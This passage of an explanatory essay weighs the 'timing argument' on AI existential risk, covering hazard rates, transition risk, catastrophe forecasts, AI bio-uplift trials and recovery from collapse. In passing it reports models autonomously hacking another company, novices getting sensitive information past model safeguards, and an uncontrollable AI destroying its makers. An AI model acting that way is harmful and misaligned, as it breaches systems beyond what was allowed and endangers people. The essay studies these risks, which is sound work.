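# The timing argument in AI existential risk: do the benefits of superhuman AI depend on surviving until it arrives?

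## What does the timing argument claim?

The timing argument is about existential risk, the danger that a disaster will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People hope to benefit from superhuman AI, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. According to the argument, they can get those benefits only if civilisation survives until someone has built such AI and made it safe. Work on surviving until then is therefore valuable, and it is urgent because the period to be survived has already begun.

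Many writers call superhuman AI superintelligence, and some use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for an earlier stage. The benefits depend on the AI being aligned, meaning that it aims for and does what the people it serves would want on reflection. Arrival means the point at which people put superhuman AI to full use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom acknowledges in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that this may happen through a series of advances and deployments rather than on a single day. But a single date makes the trade-offs easier to see, and he expects them to carry over to the messier case.

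### The premises

No single text sets out the timing argument under that name. The label covers reasoning scattered over two decades of papers, talks and books, most of them by Bostrom, with an important share by the philosopher Toby Ord. Put together, it has five premises:

1. The benefits of superhuman AI come only after its arrival.
2. Somebody has to survive until then to receive them.
3. Civilisation might fail before arrival.
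4. Such a failure would be permanent, so nobody could try again later.
5. Work done now can make such a failure less likely.

The value of that work is then the size of the benefits multiplied by how much the work raises the chance of receiving them. If the benefits are vast, even a small increase is very valuable. The work is urgent because people can prevent a disaster only before it happens, and nobody can now lower the risk that the world ran last year.

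The premise that benefits come only after superhuman AI arrives is almost true by definition if only superhuman AI could provide them. It is weaker for benefits that people could achieve without it. Bostrom's 2026 list of hoped-for benefits includes cures for all diseases, therapies that reverse ageing, help in avoiding wars and defences against new bioweapons. Human researchers would presumably find some of those cures anyway, but later. The argument holds only if humans would never achieve a large part of the benefits on their own, or would achieve them too late to matter.

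### What counts as failure

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot escape. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he illustrated collapse with a disaster that wrecks the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, and dystopia with a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world and never loses power.

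Civilisational collapse is the worldwide breakdown of industrial society, with survivors who may or may not rebuild. It is an existential catastrophe only if there is no recovery, though people often treat the two as the same. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) quotes at length a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that explains why the difference is so large. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all the human history that might still follow.

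Bostrom's classification in that paper shows a limit of the timing argument. Two of its four classes, human extinction and permanent stagnation (which includes unrecovered collapse), would keep humanity from ever reaching advanced technology. In the other two, humanity does reach it, but could do so in a dismally and irreparably flawed way, or reach it in good shape and ruin everything afterwards. Surviving until the technology arrives doesn't protect against these last two.

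### Dangers that accumulate and dangers that come once

The hazard rate of a disaster is the chance per year that it happens, provided it has not happened yet. Even a small hazard rate adds up to a large risk over time. If the rate stays at 1%, the chance of avoiding the disaster is about 90% for ten years, 61% for fifty years, and 37% for a century.

A state risk is a danger that builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war. A transition risk is a danger that the world faces once, in passing from one condition to another. The transition that matters here is bringing superhuman AI into use. *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though a few earlier mentions exist. Bostrom calls the one-off kind a step risk, while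 Ord prefers the term transition risk.

Bostrom's 2026 paper illustrates both kinds of risk with a patient who has advanced heart disease. The patient faces a state risk, a small chance of a fatal attack every day until treated. Bypass surgery is a transition risk because it carries a much higher chance of death, all of it during the operation. If the surgery works, the patient gets many more years in better health. A better surgeon might become available if the patient waits, but the daily risk of a fatal attack continues in the meantime.

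The longer a state risk lasts, the more likely the disaster becomes, so there is always some reason to eliminate the risk sooner. In the wiki entry's example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. There is no such presumption in favor of speed for a transition risk, because it depends on the conditions in which people attempt the transition. Delay may improve those conditions, worsen them or leave them unchanged.

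According to the same entry, most of the danger probably lies in transitions, because natural risks are mostly state risks, while human-made risks, which make up most of the total, are more often transition risks. This inference is rather loose. Some human-made risks, such as nuclear war, are state risks, and the rough sorting doesn't show how much of the total they account for.

Both kinds of risk enter into the chance of ever receiving the benefits. With a constant hazard rate *h*, a wait of *T* years and a transition risk *x*, that chance is

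$$(1-h)^T \times (1-x)$$

The overall chance of success is the chance of surviving until superhuman AI arrives multiplied by the chance of surviving the transition to it, so raising the first chance matters less when the transition is more dangerous. If the transition risk is 50%, raising the chance of surviving until then by one percentage point adds only half a point to the overall chance of success. On this argument, someone who thinks superhuman AI will almost certainly kill everyone has little reason to care about surviving until it arrives.

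### Why delay is cheap and failure is not

The claim that the benefits are vast enough to outweigh everything else goes back to Bostrom (2003). *Astronomical Waste* is about advanced technology in general and the settlement of space, and it barely discusses superhuman AI. The timing argument applies the paper's arithmetic to superhuman AI by treating its arrival as the way to reach that kind of future.

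Bostrom begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star's energy might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore support about 10²⁵ simulated human lives at a time, and all the stars together about 10³⁸. Each century of delay loses that many potential lives, or something like 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a simulated person could be a person, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

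Bostrom rejects the idea that this calls for the greatest possible haste, though he acknowledges that it seems to. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. A delay therefore loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all of it. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

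The paper does not spell out the derivation, but a short one gives the same figure. Suppose the good future would end a billion years from now no matter when it began, and each year of it would have about the same value. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point is then worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. Delay loses less expected value when success is uncertain, because humanity gets the value only if it succeeds. If the chance of success is about even, a percentage point is worth nearly 20 million years. A separate calculation, using a figure from *The Precipice*, gives the same order of magnitude. Galaxies are receding beyond our reach, and Ord estimates that this loses about one part in five billion of humanity's potential each year. At that rate, losing 1% would take 50 million years.

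Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian should minimise existential risk. He later restated the maxim as maxipok, the rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The later version holds even without space travel. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are at stake. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

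Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value lost by expanding into space late, but authors who use it now usually mean the value lost by never expanding, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes.

The same calculation shows how heavily the argument depends on the loss being permanent. If a collapse set humanity back ten thousand years and the survivors then recovered fully, it would be horrific for those who lived through it, but the loss on Bostrom's scale would equal that from an increase in extinction risk of only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

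The exchange rate between years of delay and percentage points of risk also rests on two moral assumptions. One is that value adds up across lives and counts the same whenever it occurs. If a decision-maker instead discounts the future at a constant 1% a year, each year of delay loses about 1% of everything at stake. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies only a year or two of delay when the chance of success is at least 50%. Bostrom thinks his case against waste still holds with some discounting, but the ten-million-year figure plainly does not hold at that rate.

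The other assumption is the impersonal view, which counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on our choices. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of particular people, in this case those alive now. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster broadly comparable to world poverty or disease. If some of those people might live long enough to enjoy the benefits, speed becomes a goal alongside safety.

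### A safer wait or a shorter one

People draw two practical conclusions from the premises. The first is to make the wait for superhuman AI safer by lowering the hazard rate of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that could end civilisation before it arrives. Ord told Fitch that, as a rough guess, ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. The second is to shorten the wait by developing superhuman AI sooner. Both raise the chance of surviving until it arrives, and people can easily move from one conclusion to the other without noticing.

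They can conflict, because haste may raise transition risk. Take a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and some invented figures for the crossing:

- Arrival in 20 years with a transition risk of 10%: 0.961 × 0.90 = 86.5% chance of success.
- Arrival in 10 years with a transition risk of 15%: 0.980 × 0.85 = 83.3% chance of success.

Hurrying raises the chance of surviving the wait by two percentage points but lowers the chance of surviving the transition by more than that. In this example, it improves the overall chance of survival only if the transition risk stays below about 11.8%. Halving the hazard rate over the full 20 years makes the wait as safe as halving its length does, and it leaves the transition risk at 10%, so the overall chance of survival is 88.2%. With a hazard rate of 2% a year, however, the early date gives a 69% chance of survival, compared with 60% for the later date.

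So the size of the state risks matters a lot, and opinions about it differ. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that he judged the state risks before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. He therefore thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad on the impersonal view, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner.

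The notes also record a dissent by Kenzi Amodei, based on the Great Filter. We can detect about 10²² stars and see no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so at least one step between a lifeless star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, it is probably not an AI that seizes control and expands through space, since such an AI would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. Other dangers, perhaps ones nobody has thought of, would then deserve more weight, especially those that come before AI. This argument is suggestive at best, because the hard step may lie behind us, for instance in the origin of life. One reader in the group also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving the planet.

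Another argument for a shorter wait concerns the order in which dangerous technologies appear. In a talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) argued that if humanity will eventually build both superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, it must face the dangers of superintelligence in any case. It had better face them first, because superintelligence could remove the risks of nanotechnology, but not the reverse. At that point in the talk, he inferred that one should oppose extra funding for nanotechnology. The argument can also sound like a reason to speed up AI, but slowing nanotechnology secures the right order just as well, without rushing the transition to superintelligence.

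He offered the nanotechnology case mainly as a warning. Each new consideration in it reversed the practical conclusion, from funding the work to opposing it and back again, and he saw no clear reason to think the reversals had ended. The timing argument is unstable in the same way. The need to survive until superhuman AI arrives becomes a reason to hurry, but hurrying makes the transition more dangerous, and the five premises do not determine where this reasoning should stop.

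They also don't establish how high the hazard rate is before arrival, or whether the survivors of a collapse could rebuild. The case for a shorter wait also assumes that arrival would end the other dangers. The time of perils hypothesis implies this, since it holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through a limited period. The best date depends on how fast safety work lowers transition risk, which is a separate question, as is whether that date changes when only people alive today count. Even someone who accepts every premise still has to decide which work to do first, what can wait until superhuman AI can help, and how much effort should go to making the future good rather than ensuring there is one.

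## How likely is civilisation to fail before superhuman AI arrives?

The chance that civilisation fails first depends on the risk per year, the length of the wait and what counts as failure. For causes other than AI, the higher published estimates imply roughly a 1.5% chance of permanent failure over the next twenty years, and the lower ones about 0.02%. Much of that gap comes from different definitions of failure. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is far more likely than one that leaves almost no survivors, and few forecasts cover the case in between, a collapse without recovery.

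### From a yearly rate to a total

Suppose the hazard rate *h* stays constant. Divide each year into *n* equal parts, so that the chance of disaster in any one part is about *h*/*n*. The chance of getting through *T* years is then (1 − *h*/*n*) multiplied by itself *nT* times. As the parts get smaller, this product approaches e^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718. The chance of failing at some point during the wait is whatever remains:

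$$P(\text{failure within } T \text{ years}) = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

Compounding once a year, as in the earlier formula, gives almost the same answer when the rate is small. The rates in this table are illustrations, not estimates:

| Hazard rate per year | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.8% | 13.9% |

For small risks, the probability of failure is close to *h* times *T*. For larger risks, multiplying gives too high a figure (15% rather than 13.9% in the last cell) because it counts the risk in later years in full, even though civilisation may already have failed by then.

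The formula also works in reverse. If a forecaster gives a probability *p* of disaster within *T* years, the matching constant annual rate is −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*. A 4% chance over 78 years, for example, is about 0.05% a year. We can use these rates to compare forecasts that cover different periods, though the forecasts may still be about different events.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and other causes

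Ord's 2020 figures are the best known. He put the total chance of existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 6. His estimates were 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* lists 1 in 1,000 for climate change. He explained how he reached some of these estimates in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. If the AI risk is independent of the others, the total leaves about 7.4% for everything except AI, or 0.077% a year. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers should show "the right order of magnitude" and nothing more precise.

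Ord's estimate for natural risks is his best-supported one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument assumes that the risk hasn't grown over time, which is uncertain for natural pandemics. It doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, since neither has been around for even one century.

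The largest attempt to collect such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win money for persuading others.

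The tournament kept two outcomes apart. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar sets the superforecasters' median answers beside Ord's estimates, which cover a slightly longer period and use his broader idea of existential catastrophe:

| Cause | More than 10% die, by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
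|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Ord and the superforecasters disagree mainly over engineered pathogens, where his figure is 330 times their extinction figure. His broader definition probably accounts for some of this, but he also puts great weight on intent. Natural selection favours viruses that spread, and killing the host is at most a by-product, whereas a weapons programme or a cult could try to design a disease that kills everyone. He is less worried about laboratory work that makes existing diseases somewhat more dangerous, because even those diseases would be unlikely to kill everyone.

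The 13 specialists in the tournament put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, twice the superforecasters' 4%, but they put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed less about whether a nuclear war would happen than about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Participants also had no agreed base rate to start from, because there has never been a nuclear catastrophe, but Hiroshima and Nagasaki count as one or two hostile uses in 77 years.

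The superforecasters' nuclear forecasts imply a fairly steady rate of catastrophe, 0.06% to 0.07% a year until 2050 and about 0.045% a year after that. A constant *h* therefore approximates their view of nuclear risk tolerably well.

The timing argument depends on the chance that civilisation fails permanently, which should lie somewhere between the tournament's figures for mass death and extinction. Killing a tenth of humanity needn't bring down civilisation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, though over decades rather than five years, and civilisation survived. The extinction figure, however, leaves out a collapse whose survivors never rebuild. Adding the superforecasters' medians for the three causes in the table gives roughly 5.8% for mass death and 0.09% for extinction, though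 medians don't strictly add. Those totals correspond to 0.077% and 0.001% a year, or 1.5% and 0.02% over twenty years.

The first of these rates is the same as Ord's for everything except AI, but it covers disasters that civilisation might well survive, whereas Ord's covers only permanent ruin. The chance of permanent ruin depends on how often survivors would rebuild.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median forecasts, for all causes including AI, of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction by 2100 among experts, compared with 9% and 1% among superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

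There are reasons to distrust both sets of numbers. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long taken these dangers seriously. The format of the answers may also matter. In a separate survey of the general public, people who answered in odds rather than percentages put the risk about six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among participants who were used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared answers on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Even if one group had done better on these short-range questions, it might not have been better at judging the risk by 2100.

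### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

More recent forecasts cover AI in more detail than the other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular poll of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The survey used the same threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert gives a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one directly caused by AI.

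The 5% difference between these figures isn't an estimate of the risk from everything else. They are medians of answers to separate questions, and there may be no expert who gave both answers. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was about 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Some experts objected to separating AI from other risks because they expected AI to be involved in nearly every route to catastrophe.

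War looks much more likely when the threshold for deaths is lower. Four members of Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, gave probabilities between 10% and 40% for a third world war in the following decade, and their combined estimate was 15%. That is about 1.6% a year, some twenty times the rate of mass death calculated above. Their comments suggest that they had in mind a war that kills at least ten million people, roughly one person in 800. Such a war would be comparable to the worst of the twentieth century but would fall far short of ending civilisation, so it would be a mistake to use 1.6% in the formula as the rate at which civilisation fails.

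### Averaging over arrival dates

The other number in the formula, *T*, is also uncertain. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AGI will exist. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

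Other groups take much earlier dates seriously. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 450 strategists and foresight practitioners, lists AI that matches or surpasses human capabilities among the developments that respondents foresaw within ten years. That phrase is vaguer than the panel's definition, and respondents didn't necessarily think the developments they foresaw were probable. Some forecasters date a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A company could reach that point years before AI had mastered every other office job. All of these dates are for milestones short of the arrival of superhuman AI.

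The panel may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress. It was asked to forecast the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time human experts need for them. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Software tasks are only a small part of what the AGI definition requires, though, so the result is only weak evidence about whether 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI.

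Whatever the forecast, it's wrong to take its median date and read the risk off the table. The risk has to be worked out for each possible date and then averaged, with each date weighted by its probability. The panel's answers make a convenient example because they divide into five equal parts: a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 20% between then and 2050, 20% between 2050 and 2065, 20% between 2065 and 2100, and 20% later or never. Suppose, generously, that arrival comes at the same time as AGI. With one representative year for each part, and a hazard rate of 0.1%, the sum looks like this:

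| Representative arrival, each with a 20% chance | Wait from 2026 | Chance of failing first | Share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 8 years | 0.8% | 4% |
| 2045 | 19 years | 1.9% | 9% |
| 2057 | 31 years | 3.1% | 15% |
| 2080 | 54 years | 5.3% | 26% |
| 2120 | 94 years | 9.0% | 45% |

The average risk is 4.0%, compared with 2.4% using only the headline date of 2050. The two latest dates have a combined probability of 40% but account for about 71% of the risk, while the two earliest, which are just as probable, account for 13%. At these low rates, the total risk is roughly *h* times the mean wait, which is 41 years here. A few very late dates can raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

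The year 2120 is a guess at what "later or never" means, and using 2200 instead raises the average to 5.4%. If superhuman AI never arrives, nobody would receive its benefits even if civilisation lasted, so the question changes. Some panellists may also have assigned part of that last 20% to the chance that a disaster stops AI research, in which case the calculation counts some of the danger twice.

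For someone confident that superhuman AI will arrive within five years, the same rate gives a risk of only about 0.5%. State risk therefore matters most to people who think superhuman AI is probably far off, and less to those who expect it soon, unless they also think the next few years are unusually dangerous.

### How AI may change the rate before it arrives

The hazard rate can change from year to year, in which case the formula uses the sum of the yearly rates instead of *h* times *T*. Ten years at 0.1% followed by ten at 0.5% give a 5.8% chance of failure, the same as twenty years at 0.3%. AI that falls well short of superhuman could raise the rate by helping people make weapons, break into computer systems or upset the balance between rival states. It could also lower the rate by improving defences.

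In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The 2050 figures average about 0.04% a year in the slow case and 0.2% in the rapid one.

Putting these rates directly into *h* could count some of the danger twice. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so much of the danger may come at or after its arrival. That part is transition risk and doesn't belong in the hazard rate as well. The survey doesn't distinguish between a terrorist attack aided by a chatbot in 2028 and a disaster caused by an uncontrollable superhuman system in 2040.

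Researchers have done the most direct tests in biology. The fear is that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, will give expert skills to people who want to cause mass death but don't know how. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading LLMs as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests.

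The main result showed no significant difference between the groups. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. People with LLMs did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

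So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. They had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at the rates they saw. The null result is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one working process. It did not test people who already had training.

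Before the trial's results were known, experts and superforecasters predicted that LLMs would more than double novices' success rate, from 12% to 27%. The trial found no such effect. The forecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI depend on many other judgements, but if they include the same assumption about novices, they may be somewhat too high for the near term.

Computer-based tests suggest the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, specialists averaged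 22% and novices with LLMs 28%, while recent LLMs alone scored between 55% and 61%.

Part of the difference is probably due to manual skill, which laboratory work requires and no chatbot can supply. Participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits this explanation. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* describes an analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND, which found that the LLMs had also often given wrong advice. Wrong advice is a less reassuring explanation than lack of manual skill, which would be a more lasting barrier, because newer models may make fewer mistakes.

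A biological attack also requires intent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says successful attacks are exceedingly rare, partly because the people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise. AI could give them that expertise. As of autumn 2026, however, there was no known public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety nevertheless told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that a biological weapons incident affecting a whole society was possible within a year.

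Longterm Wiki cites another expert survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% with advances in AI. An epidemic is a much smaller event than the fall of civilisation, so using 1.5% as the hazard rate would repeat the mistake about world war.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more concrete, but the harm it shows is even further from extinction. The Irish Times reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses on that scale would not end civilisation. Damage to food, power and water systems is a more serious danger. When the panel considered how AI might cause at least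 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, its members most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. The median expert put the chance of an event of that size by 2050 at 62%. The survey did not cover how often such an event would grow into a worldwide collapse.

Claims about war between rivals rest more on argument than on measurement. OpenAI has described a world in which AI compresses a century of military science into each decade. Nuclear submarines deter an attack because an enemy can't find them all and so can't prevent retaliation. If AI made them easy to detect, a government might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early. The navy would have no time to adapt, because a submarine fleet takes decades to plan and build. This is a plausible way for *h* to rise, but nobody has shown that AI can make submarines easy to detect. Great-power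 war also poses risks beyond the direct effects of nuclear war. Ord attributes more than a percentage point of existential risk to great-power war, over ten times his figure for nuclear war itself.

Most of the evidence on defence concerns funding and rules. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its tasks include speeding up work on vaccines and keeping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The United States has imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, and a start-up called Radical Numerics says its model can recognise both natural and AI-designed pathogens. Any of these might lower the yearly risk, and faster vaccine development would also help against natural pandemics. So far, though, the effect of most of these efforts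 on that risk is unknown, whereas the tests of misuse at least measure what people can do with AI.

A smaller disaster could also prompt governments to act. Some panel members expected warning events to lead to protective laws before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. Others feared that rapid progress would leave too little time. If the optimists are right, *h* could rise for several years and then fall well before superhuman AI arrives.

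## Would the benefits be lost for good?

If disaster strikes before superhuman AI arrives, humanity may still get the benefits later. The benefits are lost for good if people die out or civilisation collapses permanently. If civilisation collapses but recovers, people may build superhuman AI centuries or millennia late. If it holds together, the delay may be only some years. On Bostrom's scale, such delays lose almost none of the benefits, although people alive now would miss out.

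It would be hard to know at the time whether a collapse was permanent or temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, so survivors who haven't rebuilt by a given date may still do so later.

### The share lost

A simple formula gives the share of the expected benefits that these disasters would cost:

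$$\text{share lost} = p(\text{extinction}) + p(\text{collapse}) \times (1 - R \times V)$$

*R* is the chance that survivors recover far enough to try again. *V* is the value of that second attempt relative to the first, accounting for each attempt's chance of failure. If both attempts offered the same benefits, but the first had a 90% chance of a safe transition to superhuman AI and the second had 81%, *V* would be 0.9.

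Take a 0.1% chance of extinction, a 2% chance of collapse, a 90% chance of recovery and a *V* of 0.9. Then *R* × *V* is 0.81, so each collapse costs 19% of the benefits on average. The total is 0.1% + 2% × 0.19 = 0.48%, or about half a percent. Collapse accounts for nearly four-fifths of it, even though survivors usually recover. The result changes a good deal with *R* and *V*:

| Chance of recovery (*R*) | Relative value of second attempt (*V*) | Share lost |
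|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.12% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.48% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.6% |

The formula leaves out the deaths themselves, which are a grave loss on any moral view. A collapse that killed 90% of humanity would kill more than seven billion people, even if their descendants later recovered everything.

*Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that people who worry about extinction have neglected permanent collapse, which may be nearly as bad and more likely. In the example above, permanent collapse has a probability of 0.2%, twice that of extinction.

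### Would anyone be left to rebuild?

The most detailed work on this is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), which considers three catastrophes. The first kills half of humanity but leaves infrastructure and climate intact. The second kills 90% and brings severe cooling, as a nuclear war might. The third kills 99.99% and leaves 800,000 people. Rodriguez judged extinction within about a generation exceedingly unlikely in the first case and still fairly unlikely in the third. She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

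She expects leftover supplies to keep a reduced population alive for between one and ten years, long enough for people to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Probably one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. A few hundred people, or a thousand at most, might be enough to repopulate the world.

Humanity would also be more likely to survive because the survivors would be scattered. Suppose eight million people remain, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%, but this assumes that a group the size of a small city would almost certainly die out.

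This calculation treats each group's fate as independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that it understates the danger if the groups share the same threats. A nuclear winter, for example, would ruin harvests in many places at once. She replies that hardly any disaster is equally bad everywhere, and parts of the Southern Hemisphere might still be able to grow food. But she also gives an example that suggests fitness and supplies may not be enough without local knowledge. The Franklin expedition, more than a hundred well-equipped explorers, slowly died in an Arctic region where the Inuit had long known how to hunt.

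### Could the survivors rebuild industry?

Surviving is probably easier than rebuilding. In a draft written in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022, Rodriguez put the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. She warned that parts of the draft were likely to be substantially wrong, and the estimate is much less certain than it looks.

She started from a guess that industry takes about 10,000 years to appear once people have farming. She then estimated how much faster or slower a second attempt would go:

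| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and ruins | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

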